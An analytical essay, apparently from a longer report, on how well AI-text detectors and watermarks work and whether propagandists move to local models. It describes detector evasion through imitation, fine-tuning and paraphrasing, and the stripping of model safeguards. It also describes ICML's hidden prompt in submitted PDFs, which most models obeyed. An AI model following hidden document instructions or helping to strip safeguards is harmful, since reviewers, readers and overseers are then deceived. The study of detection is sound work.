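Epoch AI ran a similar test in June 2026 with newer models and 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Each model then wrote from a short prompt and, separately, in imitation of a particular author.

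| Test | Model | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, matched passages | GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, short prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 2% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 8% |
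| | GPT-5.5 | 5% | 10% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 14% |

More capable models were no harder to detect when they wrote in their usual style, but imitation helped them evade detection, particularly in scientific writing, where Pangram missed a quarter of the passages. Some of those misses were passages that Pangram labelled "mixed". Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections lowers its overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

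A detector can make no mistakes on a sample and still have an error rate above zero. One that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 independent ones. Epoch AI's passages weren't fully independent, because each author supplied five. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero also made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but that result alone is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

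Short texts are harder to recognise, but shortness hurts watermark detection more. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 1.5% of product reviews and 6.7% of restaurant reviews from any model. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written product reviews and 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews. These figures are rough because they come from a few dozen reviews per model. Even so, a website screening short reviews would probably learn more from Pangram than from a watermark check.

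### Expert readers

Readers in the election experiment by Williams and colleagues were poor at recognising machine text, as were members of the public in other experiments. People who often use chatbots for writing can be much better at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave readers English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by hosted models. Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for machine text, and they were confident in their answers.

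Five frequent users of language models, who received no training or feedback, judged 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one, an article by OpenAI's o1-pro that they took to be human-written. Among automatic detectors, Pangram did about as well, while GPTZero caught 85% of the machine-written articles and Binoculars caught 67%. Binoculars' detection rate depended heavily on the model, falling from 100% for unaltered articles by GPT-4o to 73% for those by o1-pro.

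The experts looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that models tend to write "notes" or "explains" where people repeat "says". Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, because that expert took informality as a sign of a human author.

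Paying five experts $2 each to judge an article costs $10, while Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at about two cents a passage. A panel might suit a serious disciplinary case, where its members can also explain their reasons, but not a website with millions of reviews.

### Tests on open-weight models

All the machine text in the table and in the test by Russell and colleagues came from hosted models. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best large test that covers open-weight models, a competition to detect text from 11 models. Six were open-weight, including Mistral 7B with and without chat training, and they produced about 70% of the machine text. Pangram caught 99.3% of all the machine text, and a detector by the American contractor Leidos caught 99.4%, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human text. Even if all the text Pangram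 missed came from open-weight models, it would have caught 99% of their text. Binoculars, which was not trained on any of the 11 models, caught 79% of the machine text.

That is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise text from open-weight models, but the task was easy. A school could not accept a 5% false-positive rate, and the competitors had training text from every model in the test. Some differences between the human and machine text were also accidental. For instance, only the machine-written recipes had numbered steps. When the organisers removed the worst of these clues, one detector's score fell by three points.

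Local users can choose a model whose text a detector was never trained on. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), detectors trained only on ChatGPT's text had more trouble with an unfamiliar subject than with an unfamiliar model. They were tested on text from five open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all of which run on home computers. The measure was the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, where 50% is guessing. On the same kind of questions as in training, one detector reached 98% to 99% for all five models. On a different set of questions, a second fell to between 50% and 61% whichever model wrote the answers, though a third stayed above 90%.

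*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that well-trained detectors also confidently labelled human text as machine-written when it came from an unfamiliar field.

Other research detectors have struggled with new models. The best method in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) was right 92% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 69% for GPT-5. It had not been trained on text from any of the three. Adding GPT-5's text to the training data improved the results but did not fully solve the problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that classifiers based on measured features of style varied greatly in how much text they missed from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

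These are research detectors, and commercial companies can retrain theirs when a new model appears. Until they do, detecting text from a new download such as Qwen4-35B-A3B depends on the model's resemblance to older ones.

### Models without chat training and fine-tuned models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions helpfully, which gives chatbots much of their style. Developers of open-weight models often publish both versions. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had both versions of two models small enough to run at home continue from a single opening sentence, then ran the continuations through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero.

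When models continued an opening sentence written by a person, Pangram rated text from the base version of Llama-3-8B 98.8% likely to be human on average, and text from the chat version 17.1%. GPTZero's figures were 96.7% and 30.3%, and the gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B. This is some of the most direct evidence on how commercial detectors treat chat models small enough to run at home. The detectors recognise most of the chat models' text, though apparently with less certainty than they recognise text from hosted models. The unusual task may explain part of that difference, because human opening sentences made the continuations look slightly more human.

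Pangram argues in *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) that detection will remain possible because each model is in effect a single author with fixed habits, and because training an assistant to be helpful, clear and readable limits how it can write. The result for base models supports the second reason, but it also means that a detector may be recognising assistant training rather than machine authorship.

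Detectors can in principle recognise base-model text. Base versions of open-weight models produced about 35% of the machine text in the competition, so Pangram must have caught at least 98% of their output at the 5% threshold. But that text was more repetitive than human writing, which probably made it easier to recognise. Base models are also awkward to use, since they continue a text instead of following a request for an essay.

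Fine-tuning can change how a model writes without removing its ability to follow instructions. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared literary passages of up to 450 words from ordinary chatbots with passages from a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on the work of the author it was imitating. Pangram detected 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages and 3% of the fine-tuned model's, while GPTZero detected 91% and 0%. The fine-tuned text contained fewer clichés, and even readers with advanced degrees in creative writing preferred it to passages by trained human writers.

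Chakrabarty and colleagues were studying copyright, so they didn't train for the purpose of evading detectors. They also used OpenAI's service, which gives the company a record of the training. Fine-tuning a local model leaves no such record, though they didn't test whether a small model would evade detectors as well. People can also adapt models specifically to escape detectors.

A good detector will usually recognise text that someone has copied from a popular chat model they downloaded, so the third premise of the futility argument is mostly wrong in that case. It is much closer to right when someone alters the model. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content describes post-hoc detection as immature, which seems fair for altered models. This difference partly reconciles the futility argument with Sean Goedecke's remark that detectors already catch most machine text. Most people who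 pass off machine text probably use ordinary chatbots in the ordinary way, whereas the futility argument is about people who take more trouble.

### What a flag says about one person

The strength of a detector's evidence depends on how common machine-written text is. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

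| Machine-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 52% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human text and a fifth of 10,000 student essays are machine-written, about 96% of its flags are right, but it wrongly flags 80 honest students. If only one essay in a hundred is machine-written, most flagged students are innocent. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) made this argument against a competitor that wrongly flagged 9.24% of human text. That detector would wrongly flag about 915 students in the second case.

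Checking more than one text per person raises the chance of falsely flagging that person. An honest applicant who submits four essays has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1% per essay, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect in essays from before ChatGPT. False positives were rare for single essays when the researchers counted only clear "AI" verdicts. For GPTZero, they rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

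A detector can also correctly flag text that a model has edited when the writer has broken no rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of a sample of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after a language model had lightly edited them. It also flagged 80% of lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts from the earlier period and 49% from the later one. A student who used a local model to polish her own essay could therefore be flagged just as if the model had written it, even where the rules allow polishing.

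A second detector helps only a little. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero checked 500 articles Pangram had flagged and judged 108 to be human-written. A university that acted only when both detectors agreed would make fewer false accusations but miss more machine text. It also couldn't assume that the detectors' errors were independent, because an unusual writing style might mislead both.

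No company holds records of a local model's use, so a fair inquiry into a student's essay would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation in which the student explains it.

### Estimating how much text is machine-written

False flags matter less to someone who wants to know how common machine text is, because the errors can be subtracted. If f is the share of essays flagged, the estimated share of machine-written essays in the example is

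p = (f − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)

In the 20% case, the detector flags 1,880 essays, so f is 18.8% and the formula gives 20%. In the 1% case, it flags 189, and the formula gives 1%. These estimates are correct only if the error rates used in the formula are correct. If a researcher wrongly put the false-positive rate at 0.5%, the first estimate would rise only slightly, to 20.4%, but the second would rise to about 1.6%. Testing the detector on old texts of the same kind, as the admissions study did, reduces this risk.

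Local models create an error that can't be found by testing the detector on old human texts. If half of the 2,000 machine-written essays came from altered local models and the detector caught only 10% of those, it would flag 1,080 essays in all, and the formula would put the share of machine text at 11% instead of 20%. So published estimates of this sort are best read as measuring the machine text that current detectors recognise.

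### Compared with a watermark

In the university example, a flag is 90 times as likely for a machine-written essay as for a human one. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' strict green-list test, a flag was about 30,000 times as likely for watermarked text as for unmarked text. If all 100 machine-written essays in the 1% case carried that watermark, the test would flag about 98 of them and probably none of the 9,900 human ones. Google's SynthID-Text gave much weaker evidence when Zhao and colleagues tested it with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text. It caught 99% of marked 200-token passages, so a positive result alone was hardly stronger evidence than the detector's.

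A watermark's main advantage is that its owner can calculate the false-positive rate mathematically and set a stricter threshold for serious accusations. A detector's rate is estimated from samples of human writing and may be wrong for people the samples leave out. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. Binoculars classified 99.67% of a similar set correctly, and Pangram says its recent versions have reduced such errors. But a university that teaches in a less common language, or in an unusual subject, would have to test the detector on its own students' older work to know how far to trust a flag.

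## Do people who misuse AI leave hosted services for local models?

A good detector recognises most text from an ordinary local chatbot, but it doesn't reveal who typed the prompt. Companies that host models can often identify the user, a risk that running a model offline removes. The fourth premise of the futility argument is that people with something to hide will therefore switch to local models.

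### What a hosting company sees

A company that hosts a model has records of each user's account, the payment details of paying customers, and the time and network address of each connection. It also receives every prompt and uploaded file, and it can look for patterns across accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a collection of case studies, shows how investigators combine these clues. The users of one group of accounts drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly worked mainland business hours, and connected through VPNs (virtual private networks), which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. Some scam workers in Cambodia were less careful and identified themselves, for instance by asking ChatGPT for tax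 advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

Prompts can also reveal a purpose that the finished text hides. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that requested comments blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Many real Americans make the same complaint, so a reader on X would have had little reason to suspect the comments. But the users asked ChatGPT in Chinese to pose as Americans, and uploaded a report on setting up social media accounts that platforms would not detect. A watermark could have shown that ChatGPT wrote the comments, but not who requested them or why.

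If the model runs offline, no company has any of these records.

### Matching a text against stored outputs

A hosting company can also check whether a suspicious text resembles anything its model has written. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023).

1. The company stores every output, together with a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning.
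2. When someone submits a text for checking, the software computes the same kind of vector for it.
3. The software finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

If q is the vector of the submitted text and yᵢ that of the i-th stored output, the similarity score is

score = maxᵢ (q · yᵢ) / (|q| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1, and rewording lowers the score. A simpler version, which looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better in the experiments.

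Rewording weakens a watermark much more than it weakens matching against stored answers, because the content stays the same. Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it would need about 5.5 GB, so it could run on a home computer. Its heaviest rewording cut detection of a green-list watermark in GPT-2's answers from 100% to 56%, while word matching against 3,000 stored answers still caught 98% of the reworded text. Both methods were set to wrongly flag 1% of human text.

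Matching gets harder as the database grows, because more human texts will resemble something in it by chance. With 15 million stored outputs, the method caught 97% of reworded passages in the style of old books but only 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 90% with one million. Krishna and colleagues estimated conservatively that ChatGPT answered 5 million queries a day in 2023, so their largest database held about three days' worth. They suggested searching only outputs from a limited period, such as the weeks in which students were working on an assignment. Short texts are also harder to match. The method caught less than a quarter of reworded texts of 20 tokens, and its accuracy levelled off only at about 50 tokens, so it would miss many two-line comments.

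Repeated paraphrasing also makes matching less accurate. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites an experiment in which five rounds cut accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that the texts may have lost their original meaning by then, in which case the evader would have gained little.

Storage is a minor expense. Krishna and colleagues estimated that all of ChatGPT's text in 2023 took up 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. Privacy is a larger problem, as Scott Aaronson warned, because the company has to keep everyone's conversations and each answer from the checker reveals something about them. For example, someone who suspected a colleague of planning to resign could submit a likely resignation letter and see whether it matched. Krishna and colleagues proposed limiting access to trusted people such as college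 teachers, restricting the number of queries and answering only yes or no. These measures reduce the risk, but a teacher with access could still misuse the checker.

Matching text against stored outputs could also be unfair to people who use a chatbot as a proofreader. When a student asks for spelling corrections, she gets her own essay back, and the company stores it as an output. The whole essay would then count as a match, even though a watermark would appear only in the corrections.

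Even so, the method can catch some rewritten text that watermark detection misses. If someone has a local model reword a hosted model's essay, the new version may lose the watermark but still match the stored original.

### Operations that run their own models

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future concluded in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network very likely generates its articles on its own servers, using versions of Meta's small Llama 3 8B model modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Recorded Future attributes the websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. Recorded Future also found a login page for a self-hosted chatbot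 on infrastructure linked to him. It is less certain which Llama versions the network uses, because Recorded Future inferred this partly from which ones were most popular. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence paid for the servers.

Running its own model seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. One article on a fake American news site included the model's reply to its operator, which stated that the model could not visit websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these slips. CopyCop still set up more than 300 websites in 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough because it had the easy task of writing articles that were mostly rewritten news stories, which made the sites look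 genuine. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news. The stories meant to do damage were often deepfakes and invented investigations that people prepared separately.

At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan said he wanted a different model because Western ones were biased and unsuited to spreading Russian news. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning a model. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude watermarked its text at the time, so a wish to avoid watermarks is very unlikely to explain his choice.

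A larger operation in China combined local and hosted models. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI, the reports described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI found matching posts online and judged that its own models had not written them. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it reached almost nobody, and the most popular video OpenAI found had four views.

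OpenAI learned of the local models because this person kept using ChatGPT for office work, including progress reports, after ChatGPT had refused to help with the campaign itself. A more disciplined operator would have kept the reports off ChatGPT too.

Criminals have also taken up open-weight models, although they do not always run them locally. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build paid services on models without safeguards. Customers of these services avoid the large AI companies but leave records with the criminals who run the services. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes criminals using models without safeguards, some of which can be downloaded from Ollama, as well as tricks to bypass the safeguards of legitimate models.

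In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the rise to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This only partly supports the fourth premise, because an open model may run on a third-party host and a reseller supplies access to hosted models. The hosting company still receives a reseller's prompts, but under an account that does not identify the person who wrote them. The attacks are also break-ins to computer networks, which require quite different abilities from a model than fake reviews do.

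### Operations that stay on hosted services

Many operators keep using hosted models even where the company forbids it. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, yet its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that reached ChatGPT through VPNs. An Iranian group also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which it used to improve articles attributed to seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Both groups got around a geographical ban, but that does not mean OpenAI had caught the same people before.

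Other cases do involve people who returned after being caught. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by the group STORM-2035. The October edition, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), reports that an operation Anthropic exposed that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. That actor apparently moved from one hosted service to another.

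Convenience probably explains much of this. The people behind the data-centre comments also had ChatGPT edit images, tidy up lists of usernames and write code to automate social media logins. The Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to analyse their accounts. A local model can do some of this work, but the operators would have to set up several tools to replace one subscription. When OpenAI bans an account, they only have to open another.

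OpenAI was also surprised that Chinese operators had used an American model to write about American AI, because the police operation it had described in February favoured local Chinese models. It could not determine why they had done so. One of the two groups probably worked for a private contractor with provincial government clients, so its staff may have used whichever model they found easiest.

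Some operations use a hosted model for part of their content and copy other material rather than generate it with a local model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts. The articles on its website did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators sampled 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

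### Who is missing from the threat reports

A hosting company can catch only people who use its service, so its reports are weak evidence of how many have switched to local models. Suppose monitoring catches 30% of the operations on hosted models. If 80 of 100 operations use hosted models, the companies report 24. If only 40 do, they report 12. But they would also report 12 if 80 operations used hosted models and monitoring caught only 15% of them.

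The reports may also misrepresent what each operation does. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors. OpenAI sees that paperwork in full, but it sees text from another model only if investigators find it online or a user pastes it into ChatGPT. Operators who write their propaganda with a local model and their reports with ChatGPT will therefore appear to write little for the public.

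Outside researchers can find local models that hosting companies never see, but mainly when an operator is careless. Recorded Future relied on leftover replies, an exposed login page and a man showing his script on television. An operator who checked each article before publishing it would leave far fewer clues. Neither the hosting companies' reports nor the outside researchers' reports can show whether such operators are common or rare.

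The strongest form of the fourth premise, that everyone with something to hide will leave hosted services, is false. Some state-backed operators have stayed, and others have moved only part of their work to local models. But some serious propagandists do run their own models.

### How many people run models at home

Hosted use is almost certainly much larger than local use, though the available counts measure different things. Krishna and colleagues used a figure of about 2 billion ChatGPT visits a month in 2023. Use of open models is usually measured in downloads, and altered versions on Hugging Face had more than 200 million in total, as noted in the discussion of durable watermarks. But one person can make many visits or download many models, companies download models to run on their own servers, and a single download can produce any amount of text. So neither number can be converted into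 a share of users, let alone a share of the text people misuse.

Counts of altered models show what is available. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models with altered safeguards. In its tests, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, and modified ones with substantially more. Many people who download such models may only be curious or want fiction that ordinary chatbots refuse to write.

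Provider monitoring gives students little reason to leave hosted services. A hosting company might ban a propagandist, but it is unlikely to ban a student for requesting an essay on *Hamlet*, and the student's teacher can't read the prompts. A student's decision therefore depends on watermarks and detectors. The study that found machine-written text to be widespread in admissions essays used detectors that recognise ordinary chatbot prose. Its results suggest that many applicants take little trouble to hide their use of AI, although they don't show which applicants used a local model. Zvi Mowshowitz has likewise remarked that almost nobody rewrites text until it passes the Pangram detector.

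### What it costs to switch

Switching to a local model has become cheap for anyone willing to accept a small one. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an expert says that a laptop costing about $400 can run a model with its safeguards removed. Such a laptop can hold only a small model, but the Llama models that CopyCop probably used need only about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

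The skill required has fallen even faster than the price. Removing a model's refusals used to take a senior specialist at an AI laboratory. According to WNYC, a free program called Heretic now does it after two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes. It is even easier to download a model that someone else has already altered.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using local models for short texts, though quality still is for some uses. A small altered model probably makes more mistakes like CopyCop's stray replies than a hosted model does, so its operator has to spend more time checking the output or accept that some mistakes will reach readers.

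Switching to a local model is easy for a state agency that wants thousands of articles and already employs technicians. It is harder for a student who needs one essay by tomorrow. Even if the student's laptop could run a model, the student has to learn that this is possible, choose a model and check its facts. A scammer who writes in several languages and also wants help with bookkeeping loses more by switching than either of them. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for organised propaganda and least convincing for casual cheating.

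### Since August 2026

If watermarks drive people to local models, the move should have begun in August 2026, when Anthropic started watermarking text from new Claude models. The Russian and Iranian cases can't show whether it did, because the Iranian group's articles go back to July 2025 and OpenAI announced its text watermark only three days before it published the report. Cyberattacks have risen since September, which fits the timing, but a text watermark doesn't hinder a program that breaks into networks.

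Neither the cancelled Claude subscriptions nor OpenAI's earlier survey of ChatGPT users shows whether watermarks have led anyone to switch to a local model. Customers who cancelled Claude over the watermark may have switched to one, but they could more easily have gone to ChatGPT, which still leaves most text outside the EU unmarked. OpenAI's survey asked about an unmarked rival, which need not be a local model, and people don't always do what they say they will in surveys.

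So far, watermarks also pose little risk to people who misuse AI, because few recipients of their text can use the companies' detectors. That could change if Anthropic or OpenAI opened its detector to schools and social media platforms everywhere.

OpenAI could test whether its watermark drives people away from ChatGPT by comparing how use changed after October in the EU, the only place where the watermark is on by default, with how it changed elsewhere. A larger fall in the EU would suggest that it does, but OpenAI would still have to ask the people who left whether they had switched to a rival service or a local model.

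## What is hosted watermarking worth if determined evaders can avoid it?

The last premise of the futility argument, that marking only the text of people who do not hide is worth little, holds for some uses of the mark but not others. The mark won't help a police officer find a propagandist who runs his own model. It can help an AI company keep its own chatbot's text out of its training data, and what the propagandist does hardly matters for that purpose. Teachers and editors sorting through thousands of submissions, and readers who want to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading, fall between these two cases.

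### How much AI text a detector finds

A simple model helps separate these cases. Suppose that services that mark their output produce a share h of all AI text, and that a detector can still find the mark in a share d of that text when someone checks it. The detector then finds h × d of all AI text. The figures below are for 1,000 texts, 400 of them by AI, and exclude false alarms. The values of h are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

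| Who writes the AI text | h | d | AI text found | Chance that an unmarked text is by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who edit little | 0.85 | 0.80 | 68% | 18% |
| Ordinary users who replace a quarter of the words | 0.85 | 0.17 | 14% | 36% |
| People who choose tools to avoid marks | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16% | 36% |

In the first row, the detector finds 272 of the 400 AI texts and misses 128. The unmarked texts are those 128 and the 600 human ones. If a text is unmarked, the chance that AI wrote it therefore falls from 40% to about 18%, which is useful evidence but far from proof that a person wrote it.

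The 0.17 in the second row comes from OpenAI's tests on edited text, which 樊 reported. In this model, a user who revises text that heavily is about as hard to detect as one who deliberately avoids services that watermark their output. Ordinary revision could reduce a watermark's reach as much as the switch to local models that critics concentrate on.

If evaders produce a tenth of all AI text and users who edit it lightly produce the rest, the detector still finds 63% of the total, but only about one in 40 of the texts it finds comes from an evader. A platform that counted marked posts would therefore learn very little about organised deception, although it would learn a good deal about how its ordinary users write.

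### What a missing mark tells a reader

A clean result is the weakest evidence in the cases where people are most likely to cite it. Zvi Mowshowitz worried that a cheater who had used a local model would present the negative result as proof of innocence. For someone who picked the tool to avoid a mark, the result lowers the chance of AI authorship only from 40% to 36%. A teacher who doesn't know whether a student would do that can't tell whether the remaining chance is 18% or 36%.

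Checking with a single company's detector gives even weaker evidence, because h is then only that company's share of AI text. If Claude wrote a fifth of all AI text, a clean result from Anthropic's detector would leave the same 36% chance that the text was AI-written. The result also depends on how much of the text was AI-written to begin with. On a website where AI wrote 80% of reviews, an unmarked review would still have a 56% chance of being AI-written, even with the generous values in the first row.

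In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, a comment on the Claude controversy, the legal scholar Edwards (2026) expects lawyers to exploit this uncertainty. She expects them to argue that a missing mark does or does not show that a document is genuine, depending on what suits the client. She also worries that platforms may come to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive or even untrue. According to a British parliamentary briefing she cites from earlier in 2026, no major platform had started filtering by watermark, but she thinks such filtering will eventually begin.

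### Rules that stop only the careless

Many rules that are easy to break on purpose still change what most people do. Edwards expects watermarks to keep working in ordinary consumer and commercial use. Guillaume Meyer, a developer, has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, but Edwards thinks most people won't bother with such tools. She still doubts that labelling duties are worthwhile, because the unscrupulous will evade them, and she points to the "hopeless history" of laws that required senders to label spam.

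The comparison with spam seems to deserve less weight than she gives it. Spammers had to add the label themselves, so they could evade the rule by doing nothing. With a watermark, the company adds the mark and the user has to act to remove it, so a lazy user leaves it in place. Edwards adds that evidence of someone using a removal tool could be "quite a smoking gun" in a consumer or copyright case.

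*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on careless users, which comes from the machine-learning conference ICML. The conference barred some of its peer reviewers from using language models at all. These reviewers had all either chosen that policy or said they would accept it. The organisers then added an instruction, invisible to human readers, to the PDF of every submitted paper. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

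The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers checked each case by hand and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders. Reviewers could easily have avoided detection by noticing the phrases or rewriting the text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless, who give the PDF to a model and paste in whatever comes back.

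Many of the reviewers who broke the rule were careless, even though they were machine-learning researchers with papers at stake. We can't tell whether most were, because nobody knows how many others escaped detection. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one critic, Atito, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that hidden prompts were feasible and that researchers had overwhelmingly supported them. For an organiser with some 80,000 reviews, removing several hundred bad ones is useful even if others go undetected.

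Unlike a hosted watermark, ICML's mark was placed in the document, so it would also have worked on a reviewer's local model, provided the model read the hidden text and followed it. In the organisers' tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The reviewers' behaviour is still relevant to hosted watermarks, because they had an easy way to avoid the mark and did not use it.

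### Do labels make people trust everything else?

Readers can't see a watermark, so it can inform them only if a website runs the detector and shows a label. Critics fear that readers would then assume unlabeled text was written by a human or true, so labeling text from hosted models would make text from local models seem more credible.

Researchers first found this kind of spillover with fact-checking labels and called it the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

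The most relevant experiments on AI labels for text found no such effect. In the first of two studies in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed each participant 16 news headlines. One group saw labels on only half of the AI-written headlines, and rated the unlabelled ones about the same as people who saw no labels did. The labels themselves lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for a label that said "false".

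Experiments with images did find a spillover. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 100, the labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 9 points. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points, about a fifth the size of that drop. A proportional spillover from text labels would be about half a point, which Altay and Gilardi's study was probably too small to detect.

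Most of the increase in trust in the German study seems to have been for real photographs, which people are right to trust more. Trust in those rose by 2.4 points, while trust in unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, which could be chance. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some AI images made the others seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect. Its proposed explanation is that labels suggest unlabelled images are genuine but also make people more suspicious in general, and these effects roughly cancel out.

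More worryingly, labels on AI images can mislead people about whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge claims in social media posts with images. Labels helped slightly with false claims illustrated by AI images, which people correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with AI ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones because they took the label as a sign of whether the claim was true.

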